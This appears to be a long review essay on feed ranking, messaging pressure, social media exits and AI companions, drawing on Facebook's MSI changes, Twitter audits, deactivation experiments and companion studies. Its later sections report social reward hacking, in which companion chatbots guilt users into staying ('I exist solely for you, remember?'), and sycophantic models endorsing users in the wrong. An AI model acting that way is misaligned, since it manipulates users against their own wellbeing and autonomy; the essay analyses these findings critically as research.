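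Evidence from outside the company is harder to interpret. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. A security firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but the period began after clashes over Catalan independence, which would have raised tempers however Facebook ranked its feed. More generally, a Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

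### Lowering the points for anger

Facebook cut the value of every emoji reaction in its feed ranking from five likes to four in 2018, and to one and a half in 2020. That September it reduced "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

Headlines about "five points for anger" can mislead because, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out, Facebook gave the extra weight to all the new reactions, not just anger. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At 5 points per reaction and 1 per like, anger contributed only about 2 billion points a week, against 55 billion from love and 63 billion from likes. But angry clicks clustered on particular posts and could greatly affect how those posts ranked. When Facebook set the value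 of an angry click to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

The result suggests that at least part of the harm had brought the company no benefit. But the points for anger may not have been the main fault. Suppose every reaction to the article in Maya's feed is angry, every reaction to the puppy is love, and the other points stay the same. Under the new values, the article still comes first, with 2.70 to the puppy's 1.50, because of the points for comments.

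Other proposals met more resistance. The ranking also favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares as people passed them along, and early tests showed that reducing this boost limited the spread of false posts. Facebook reduced it for political and health information in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed going further. Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to her memo, added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He had introduced MSI as a means to wellbeing, but was now prepared to reject a remedy if it materially lowered MSI.

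### What users did not choose

Facebook surveyed its users about meaningful interactions, but as Partnership on AI points out, it didn't consult them on whether interaction should be the goal or how to measure it. On its own this is a fairly weak complaint, because people rarely choose the objective of a product they use, and Facebook's users hadn't chosen the earlier ranking either. It is also unclear how a company would ask billions of people such a question.

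A stronger complaint is that Facebook assigned points without considering why users responded. Merrill and Oremus report that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, even though this made Facebook show similar content more often. Users could not easily have found this out, since Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". This was a real loss of autonomy, because the software responded to users' clicks by showing them more of what they were trying to avoid.

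The company's survey had pointed to a similar problem with reshares. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, since they saw it as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare still earned at least 5 points. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey work looked quite limited, because the document made no mention of asking people about the content of posts and comments. Without such questions, Facebook could learn that people generally value comments from friends, but not whether Maya was glad she joined the argument about the council.

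Facebook's defence is that the change was less radical and better researched than critics suppose. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company already used likes, comments and shares in ranking, that a significant amount of internal and external research led to MSI, and that the company had tested it three times on a subset of users before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that a team worked on limiting the damage. In a note that Gizmodo published, an employee also defended ranking on the grounds that usage and engagement dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned it off.

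The company is right that a feed needs some order, and a feed ranked for interaction may well respect people's wishes better than one full of video they never asked for. The argument from usage is weaker because it depends on engagement being evidence of what people want, which is the point in dispute.

### Ranking by what people say they want

One remedy is to ask people which posts they value. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth your time", and YouTube has asked about satisfaction. Engineers then train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would say, and add the prediction to the ranking score with its own weight. *Beyond Engagement* notes that people don't visit a platform to fill in surveys, that those who respond differ from those who don't, and that asking too often reduces the number of answers.

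In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement on Twitter (now X) differs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

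Tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but when the tweets were political, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18. So ranking by engagement failed to match what people wanted mainly where it favoured political anger.

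Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users got more of what they chose but less contact with people they disagreed with, a small conflict between autonomy and social connection in a broad sense.

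A modest change to the rule reduced this conflict. When tweets tied on stated preference, the researchers favoured those without hostility to the other side instead of choosing at random. Compared with both original feeds, this greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The result is encouraging but provisional, because nobody used the simulated feeds and about half the available tweets had come from Twitter's own ranking. Such a small pool may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents.

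In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran live feeds for much longer, but ranked posts by researchers' ideas of good content instead of users' stated wishes. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives. Some of the alternatives ranked posts that showed compassion or reasoning higher, for example, and another added news from varied sources.

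On average across the alternatives, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past about 1% of others. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Wellbeing didn't measurably change, and the index of good experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes accounted for most of that fall. Stray and colleagues suggest these feeds may have displaced posts people found meaningful by inserting material from accounts that users didn't follow.

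One alternative ranked constructive posts higher and insults and outrage lower. It reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, increased trust, and had no statistically significant effect on people's experience. A feed can therefore improve relations between people without becoming less pleasant to use. The time people spent on the platforms also changed little. Across the five alternatives, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook but 0.32 minutes more on X, so X's existing ranking wasn't the best one for keeping people there.

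A more direct test of stated preference would let people's own feedback change their feeds. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment in which outside researchers and Meta, Facebook's parent company, did this for volunteers over several months.

Small experiments can still miss the way Facebook's change went wrong. In both the Twitter audit and the browser study, almost everyone saw the usual feed, so publishers and politicians had no reason to write differently. When Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, publishers and politicians learned what earned 30 points and produced more of it. If a platform ranked every feed by survey answers, they would presumably start writing posts that people say they value, but nobody has yet tested how much better those posts would be.

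## Social pressure to stay available and the cost of leaving

Facebook's ranking affected which posts people saw. Messaging features can put pressure on users even when the software recommends nothing, because they affect what people expect of each other. Features that connect people can narrow their choices because friends come to expect quick replies, users stay on longer than they meant to, and leaving is hard while everyone else is still there.

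### The expectation of a reply

Suppose Priya opens a friend's message at ten in the evening and decides to answer in the morning. If the app has read receipts and an online indicator, her friend can see that she read the message and was still using the app twenty minutes later. The two may also have a streak, a count of consecutive days on which both have sent something, and a notification warns Priya that it will end at midnight. Without these features, her friend could assume she was asleep, but now her silence looks like a decision to ignore her friend, which gives her a new reason to reply at once.

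Whether Priya loses any autonomy depends on why she replies, not just on the features. Friends in different cities may welcome a daily prompt to write, and a streak then helps them do what they already wanted. But if Priya replies only to avoid seeming rude, she is like the dinner guest who attends out of guilt.

Vanden Abeele (2021), in *Digital Wellbeing as a Dynamic Construct*, argues that mobile media both support and challenge autonomy. People can reach each other and use services anywhere, at any time, but they then face pressure over whether, when and where to connect. According to the abstract of her University of Copenhagen talk, *Digital Wellbeing in a Culture of Ubiquitous Connectivity* (SODAS, 2021), smartphones control behaviour directly, through rewards that encourage addictive use, and indirectly, through "normative pressure to be available and responsive". The two call for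 different remedies, because turning off notifications can help someone resist the urge to check their phone but doesn't stop a friend from expecting an answer.

Vanden Abeele defines digital wellbeing as the experience of an optimal balance between connection and disconnection, which depends on the person, the device and the situation. On this view, designers can't aim for one right amount of contact, because a sister's message may be welcome on the train and unwelcome during a meal. But the definition relies heavily on how people feel. Someone who has been on call for years may feel perfectly balanced because she no longer remembers the alternative, just as a wife may have no wish to disagree because of how she was raised.

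Researchers have linked constant connectivity to lower autonomy and wellbeing. *Disconnecting in a Digital World* cites a 2013 study by Mazmanian and colleagues, which tied the loss of autonomy to blurred boundaries between work and personal life. These links don't show how much of the pressure comes from the technology and how much from demanding employers, who might have applied the same pressure by telephone.

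Students' reasons for refusing to leave an app give a more direct measure. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues invited American college students to join a study that might require them to deactivate an account. More than half of the Instagram users refused, and 42% mentioned not wanting to be off the platform while their friends were still on it. But 16% gave the same reason for refusing to give up map apps, where there is little to miss, so some of these answers probably express a general reluctance. The study also asked about giving up an account entirely, so the answers don't measure how much pressure comes from read receipts or streaks.

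### Using an app more than one wants to

People may also stay on an app because they find it hard to stop. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which more use now leads to more use later, and poor self-control, in which people plan to cut back but fail. They tested each with a separate intervention.

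To test habit formation, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To test self-control, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app, starting the next day. Using the tool was optional and earned them nothing, but 89% used it, and app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Someone who expected to stick to her plans unaided would have little reason to pay for it.

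The researchers then used the results to estimate how long people would spend on the apps with perfect self-control. They concluded that self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This estimate is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced, so it depends partly on the assumptions of their economic model. It also varied widely between participants, with under 10 minutes for 22% of them and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

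Social use can still reduce people's autonomy if they want to cut back. Suppose that on Sunday, Sam sets himself a 30-minute limit so that he can read to his daughter before she goes to sleep, but on Monday he spends 90 minutes in a group chat. He likes his friends and nobody forced him to stay, but he didn't act on the choice he endorses when he thinks about his week. He may have gained some connection from the chat, but even if that was worth it, he lost some autonomy.

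A plan made in advance isn't always a better guide to someone's values than a later choice. Sam may have set the limit on Sunday only because he thinks respectable fathers don't use their phones, or a friend may have needed him on Monday. But if he keeps the limit for months while free to drop it, he probably endorses it. In the experiment, the effect of the limits stayed stable over the 12 weeks.

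A delay can help distinguish temptation from a considered change of mind. Allcott and colleagues let some participants override a limit immediately, made others wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and prevented another group from extending it at all. If Sam still wants to talk to his friend after two minutes, temptation is less likely to be the whole reason. A short wait also leaves him free to help in an emergency. The researchers consider the right length of delay an open question.

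They also distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. If users could choose in advance, they would rather give up an addictive feature but keep an engaging one. Both can increase time spent, so a system that maximises time spent cannot favour engaging features over addictive ones. To tell them apart, a designer would have to ask people about their plans, or offer them limits and see which apps they restrict.

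Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, argue that treating the problem as one of self-control makes wellbeing the user's responsibility and lets platforms avoid theirs. That is a fair criticism of a company whose only change is a timer hidden in a settings menu, but it is less fair to Allcott and colleagues, who also discuss restrictions on addictive design. Still, a time limit is the wrong remedy for someone whose employer or friends expect an immediate reply, because it stops her from answering but doesn't change what they expect.

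The experiment has other limitations. It began at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before short videos became so common, and it relied on volunteers whom the researchers helped to set their limits. It also counted YouTube and web browsing, which means much of the time people wanted back may not have been social. None of the seven questions about wellbeing concerned friendship, so the results don't show whether people who cut back lost any social connection.

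### Why students would pay for everyone to leave

A time limit can help Sam because he uses his phone more than he wants to. It helps a student less if she uses Instagram as much as she thinks best, given that her friends are on it, but wishes that none of them were. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressured to use something because others do, though they would prefer it not to exist. The researchers tested for such a trap with more than 1,000 American college students.

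The researchers needed students to reveal truthfully how much they would have to be paid to give up an account for four weeks. Students chose repeatedly between keeping the account and deactivating it for a stated sum, until their answers narrowed their price to a $20 range. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a selected student would receive that offer if it was above her price. Overstating her price couldn't increase the payment and might make her miss an offer she would have accepted. Students practised on a ride-sharing account first, and the researchers planned to check compliance through screenshots and profile visits.

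The students who used TikTok or Instagram then made three decisions. First, they said how much they would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. Next, the researchers described a larger study in which they would ask every participating student at the university to leave for payment, and asked them to name their price again. Finally, they each chose whether all participants, themselves included, should deactivate or keep their accounts. Those who preferred deactivation then said how much money they would give up to bring it about.

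| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Money given up to make everyone leave | $24 | $6 |

The price of leaving falls between the first two rows because an app is less useful with fewer friends on it. In the last row, the average user would pay instead of asking for money. Two friends with exactly the average TikTok values would each pay $24 for a campus without TikTok. If that campus counts as $0, using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24 to each of them. Each would also want $55 to quit on their own, so being the only one off it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. Both would be better off if they left together, but whoever leaves first drops from −$24 to −$79, so they both stay.

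Neither friend is making a mistake. Each can choose between using TikTok and being left out, but not between a campus with TikTok and one without, so their individual choices can't show what they want most. Their usage data would look the same if they loved the app. The usual economic measure of what users gain from a product has the same weakness, because it holds everyone else's use fixed.

Being in such a trap doesn't always mean losing autonomy. A man who learns English because his colleagues speak it may do so willingly, even if he wishes they all spoke Polish. The case that people have lost autonomy is stronger when they fear being excluded. Among users who would prefer the app not to exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out when asked why they still used it.

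To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or had been swayed towards deactivation by the wording, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. They found no sign of a trap there. Only 5% of respondents preferred a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. Participants might also have doubted that the campus-wide study would happen, since it required two thirds of a university's students to join. They put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, which is high enough to take the question seriously, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

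The sample is a bigger problem, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in 2023, and the most attached students presumably refused. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of the users in the experiment. The trap may therefore be real but less common than the headline figures suggest.

The result for Instagram is also fairly weak, since $6 is a small sum and 54% of users didn't place a negative value on its existence. For TikTok, 60% of users placed a negative value on its existence, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may like the idea of the whole campus taking a month off without wanting the app to disappear for good. Any rule that removed the app would also take it away from people who benefit from it.

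Companies can deepen a trap by making it worse to stay off their platforms. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. If a company tested such changes and kept whichever increased use, it could make people worse off for leaving without anyone intending this. The researchers suggest scrutinising features that mainly disadvantage non-users, and changing the default number and type of notifications. Users who want the current settings could still choose them.

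### What people lose when they leave

People feel slightly better on average after leaving an app, even though they want about $50 to leave it. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the gain after four weeks was 0.09 standard deviations on an index of wellbeing, enough to move a typical person past about 4% of others. In a 2025 experiment, an extra five weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05. In the self-control experiment, paying people to cut their use also produced a gain of 0.09, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

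People may overestimate how much they will miss an app. But the price they put on leaving may also include losses that a mood questionnaire doesn't capture, such as a missed invitation or a cousin's news heard a month late. A few people may also lose a great deal even when the average loss is small. Allcott and colleagues note that some young people use social media to find others with similar backgrounds and experiences outside their local area. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, could lose most of the people he can talk to openly. The experiments suggest that leaving for a month does little harm to most people's mood, but they don't establish that the same is true of their friendships.

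In these experiments, people also left while most of their friends stayed. When friends leave together, they can meet somewhere else. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied this in January 2025, shortly before a US ban on TikTok was due to take effect. The researchers asked 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 how much money they would want for giving up another app if the ban went ahead, if they alone had to leave TikTok, and if neither happened.

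The difference was clearest for Snapchat, which people use mainly to message each other. When users imagined leaving TikTok by themselves, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. But when they compared a ban with leaving by themselves, the share who valued Snapchat more under the ban was 15.5 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. In a follow-up survey, the most important reason was that friends might move to Snapchat. People seem to expect that a group that loses one platform will move to another.

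More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago tried a milder version, limiting Instagram and TikTok to an hour a day for two weeks. They shifted 86% of the time they cut from these apps to other social apps, compared with 9% to 41% in some earlier experiments in which people left social apps individually. The Chicago study had no control group, so something else on campus may have contributed. Bursztyn is the founder and chief executive of NOMO, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, and Gentzkow owns a stake in it.

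If the Chicago result holds up, leaving together may damage friendships less than leaving alone, but it may relieve less of the pressure than people hoped. Priya and her friends could move to an app with the same read receipts and streaks, and she would feel the same pressure there.

Some parents agree in advance to delay giving their children smartphones. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, which Allcott and colleagues describe, families pledge to wait until at least the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. Parents make this decision for their children, but the pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined since 2017.

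### Australia's minimum age

Australia has tried to coordinate children's exit from social media by law. Since 10 December 2025, the platforms it covers have had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. If the law worked as intended, a child would leave along with her friends, which is much closer to the last decision in Bursztyn's experiment than to the first.

So far, most children haven't left the restricted platforms. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and its *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys from just before the law took effect with surveys from about three months after. FBC News reports that the share of children using at least one restricted platform fell from nearly 86% to just above 81%. Daily use among teenagers fell from about 60% to 58%. According to Politis' *Most Australian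 Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban*, about half of the children who kept their accounts said platforms hadn't checked their age.

The evaluation found little change in the time children spent with friends and family. Social Media Today reports that young teenagers spent more time in messaging apps and online games, as one might expect from the Chicago students. It also reports that most children said their wellbeing changed little or not at all. These findings count against predictions of immediate harm and against hopes that children would quickly return to meeting in person.

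Averages for all children don't show much about what happens to those who leave the platforms. If 5% of children left and each saw friends for two hours less every week, the average would fall by only 6 minutes, which a survey could easily miss. An increase of two hours among those who left would be just as hard to detect.

Weak enforcement may also hurt the children who obey. A girl who closes her account while four of her five closest friends keep theirs leaves almost alone, which is what Bursztyn's students wanted the most money to do. A weakly enforced law could be worse for her than a strictly enforced one or no law. Averages across all children can't show how often this happens.

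Opinions on the social media ban depend partly on who has to follow it. AAP's *More young people like social media ban than oppose it* describes a survey of more than 1,000 Australians aged 12 to 24 by Year13, an educational technology company. Supporters outnumbered opponents overall, but more than half of those directly affected opposed the ban. A 20-year-old can support it without giving anything up, because it applies only to younger people. Respondents also worried about missing out on information, news and social connections.

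Another survey was more favourable. *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), a press release from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), reports that most parents and children saw positive outcomes for children's mental health, although half of the children kept at least some of their accounts. The institute surveyed around 2,000 people before the law took effect and about as many afterwards. The survey measured perceptions, and parents who had hoped the law would help may have been quick to notice improvements. The results are compatible with the regulator's, since people can think a rule has done some good without reporting much change in their own lives.

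The effect on autonomy will differ from child to child. A child who wanted to leave but feared being left out may be freer to do what she wants, provided her friends leave too. But a child who valued her account and used it as she intended loses a choice, whatever the law's effect on her wellbeing, and giving her no say raises the problem of paternalism. The regulator's later surveys will test both effects better if enforcement improves enough for whole groups of friends to leave.

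## Connection and dependence with AI companions and assistants

AI companions are chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. A user may find it hard to delete one because she would lose the companion itself, whereas someone who leaves TikTok may lose touch with the friends who stay. A companion takes the place of a person rather than connecting people as a feed or messaging app does, so it can affect how connected a user feels, and what she decides, without anyone else taking part.

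### What makes software a partner

Heavy use alone doesn't turn a device into a companion. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones, yet phones remain a way of reaching others. Recommendation software has a great deal of information about its users, but few feel close to it. Drawing on older research into how people respond to computers, Kirk and colleagues name two conditions for software to become a companion: it has to give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and users have to see it as the source of its messages, not as a carrier of someone else's. The software doesn't have to be clever. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA, and his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges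 with it.

A series of chats feels more like a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, when past exchanges shape later ones, and when a replacement wouldn't be the same. Kirk and colleagues expect people to feel this way more often as chatbots store more about them and do more tasks for them. Kirk and colleagues also think it matters little whether the software feels anything, because a user who believes she is in a relationship will act as if she is.

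*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to it than to anyone except a close family member. Users of ChatGPT, a general assistant, ranked it below all their human relationships. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to a plain, unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it moved towards their views of their own companions. Part of the bond may therefore come from what users bring to it, and a companion may be easier to replace than its user thinks.

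### Three dilemmas and social reward hacking

Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that these relationships create within one person, and link each to a basic need in self-determination theory. The first is between a user's present and future selves, and concerns competence. An assistant that writes every awkward email for a shy employee spares him discomfort today but leaves him no better at writing them. The second is between self-determination and influence, and concerns autonomy. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a trusted companion may gradually change what a user wants while she believes she is deciding for herself. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that undue influence is hard to distinguish from a legitimate change of mind in practice. The third is between ties to AI and ties to people, and concerns relatedness. An AI companion may ease loneliness,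 but someone used to company that never requires compromise may start to find friendships difficult.

In the earlier cases of feeds and messaging apps, connection mostly competed with autonomy, but with AI companions, a user's connection to the AI also competes with her connections to other people. An objective with a single term for connection would count an hour with her chatbot the same as an hour with her brother.

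Reward hacking is AI safety researchers' term for a system scoring well in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues extend the idea to relationships. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to shape what a user wants or believes, and so earns short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

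Suppose a company trains a companion to prolong conversations. When a user says she is going to bed, the companion sometimes wishes her goodnight and sometimes says it is sad that she is leaving. If users stay ten minutes longer after the sad replies, training will make those replies more common. Nobody has to program the software to make users feel guilty, and the software doesn't have to understand guilt. Kirk and colleagues think such behaviour can arise this way or because companies design it for profit.

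Companion apps already produce messages like these. De Freitas reports that an audit he co-wrote found manipulative tactics in five major apps when users tried to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a sample of the general public, the tactics kept people engaged for longer. De Freitas thinks they work partly because people want to look after anyone who seems distressed, so a user who leaves feels she is abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a comfort. If she stays out of guilt, she has lost autonomy just as the guilty dinner guest did, but without sparing a real person's feelings.

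### What companions offer

Manipulative goodbyes are a reason to object to how a companion is designed, but companions may still do people good. The best evidence concerns loneliness. In experiments published by De Freitas and colleagues in 2024, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use without building up from one session to the next, but even temporary relief is worthwhile for someone who is lonely.

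In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, though they weren't asked about suicide in particular. A survey can't show what would have happened to these students without the app. About 90% of the students surveyed were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, so many may have had few people to turn to.

Companions may also build confidence. Attachment theorists call a relationship a "secure base" when it makes someone feel safe enough to try things. In a six-week trial, college students given a wellness companion app became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than a comparison group. The comparison group received nothing, so some of the gain may have come from students expecting the app to help. In an American survey of 1,060 teenagers, 18% had used companions to practise social interactions. A boy who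 stammers, for example, can rehearse a phone call ten times without trying anyone's patience. De Freitas, who also co-wrote the college trial, considers the evidence for this benefit more tentative than the evidence for the others.

Respect for autonomy can also favour AI companionship. A night-shift nurse who likes talking to a chatbot at four in the morning, and still approves of the habit when she thinks it over, is acting autonomously even if her relatives wish she would join a club. Taking the chatbot away for her own good would be paternalistic, and it wouldn't give her anyone else to talk to at that hour. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond, and found that deep companionship did not depend on believing that the AI had a mind. This gives some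 reason to doubt the objection that people choose companions under the illusion that somebody is there.

However, the same survey shows a weakness in the case for companions. The closer people's bond with the AI, the more it satisfied their need for relatedness, but the groups hardly differed in loneliness. People can apparently feel cared for by a chatbot and still be lonely in the rest of their lives. A company that measured connection by asking users how close they felt to its product would miss this loneliness.

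### Trials lasting several weeks

A user who finds a chatbot comforting might have found a person more comforting. In a 2026 trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, some participants texted a highly supportive chatbot every day and others texted a randomly assigned human peer. According to De Freitas, the human peer reduced loneliness more. He notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. These differences make the comparison between human and chatbot less exact, but they are also ordinary advantages of human contact. A stranger met in person can also become a friend and introduce the user to other people. If the result holds up, a service that paired its lonely users with each other might help them more than one that kept them talking to software.

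*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21 measured loneliness and social health, including how people feel about what they do with others. Replika had no significant overall effect on either. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

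The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. If the two groups were about equal in size, a single comparison between them would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. It would probably have missed one as small as the 0.09 gain from leaving Facebook. Repeating the surveys makes small effects easier to detect, but not enough to reliably detect one of that size.

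Guingrich and Graziano also looked for differences within the chatbot group. People who wanted more connection at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact could be helpful or harmful, because the researchers measured only how far each answer was from 4, the neutral point on the scale. Answers of 2 and 6 therefore both score 2. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

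A four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT, released by Fang and colleagues in 2025, gives more cause for concern. Guingrich and Graziano cite it as evidence that people can become attached or addicted to chatbots in ways that go beyond normal technology use. De Freitas ranks it among the strongest studies supporting the worry that chatbots replace human company or weaken social skills. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can only compare kinds of chatbot use. If the heaviest users in such a trial end up the loneliest, their loneliness may have led them to talk to the chatbot more.

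### Following users for a year

Few trials last long enough to show whether friendships fade. Folk and Dunn instead followed people for 12 months to see whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness, and vice versa. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Folk and Dunn's study among those that link companion use to problems such as greater loneliness and less contact offline.

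Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had made chatbots a larger part of their daily lives in the first survey were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them by the second. This suggests that some users come to use chatbots for companionship without having sought it.

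Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the second, a year later. But people who were heavily engaged at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers allowed for their wellbeing at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person.

These links are small. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of in-person time was associated with a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in wellbeing. The loss of wellbeing through reduced human contact is therefore about 0.024 standard deviations (0.17 × 0.14).

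By Zhang and colleagues' figures, lower human contact explains less than a third of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing. They conclude that it mainly explains the link, because the rest was no longer statistically significant once they took contact into account. This overstates their result, since the remaining link was 0.06, more than twice as large as the part explained by contact, and an estimate doesn't become zero when it loses significance.

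The study also measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so it can't show whether chatbot use or reduced contact came first. Someone who started talking to a chatbot after his closest friend moved away would produce the same correlation as someone who neglected his friends for a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them. Those who did return had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had been less happy. The researchers could correct only for the differences they had measured.

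### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing companions with different things. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, say that a companion harms someone if she is worse off overall than she would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A companion might pass the first test but fail the second if, for instance, it relieved loneliness better than YouTube but made its user lose an hour's sleep by reproaching her whenever she said goodbye. Li and colleagues' trial adds a comparison with human company, which is the hardest alternative to match but also the least available to many lonely people.

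The length of a study also matters, because one conversation can make someone less lonely that night while a year of them can leave her with fewer friends. An experiment that lasts an evening can detect only the first effect. Studies also differ in how much people use the AI. Guingrich and Graziano required 70 minutes a week, which leaves plenty of time for friends, while the people in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged about five and a half hours a week.

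The studies also recruited different kinds of people. Trials assign chatbots to volunteers who might never have used one. Zhang and colleagues accepted only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters, which excluded anyone who had tried it briefly and lost interest. Companions may have little effect on most people and a large effect on the few who become absorbed in them, and an average over either kind of sample would hide this difference.

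The clearest test would randomly assign people different levels of companion use for a year and measure their human contact throughout. Researchers could instead pay existing users to stop for a month, as they have with Facebook users, but the results would be hard to interpret. In one study, Replika users expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, and expected to mourn only a pet more. If participants felt worse after stopping, they might be missing something that was good for them or going through withdrawal, and a month might be too short to tell which.

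### Flattery and dependence

People also seek companionship from software that was not designed to provide it. About three quarters of the people in Sahandi and Banks's survey named a general-purpose system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as their companion. Some of the strongest experimental evidence about relationships concerns these assistants' tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

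Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that each of these people was in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour 51% of the time.

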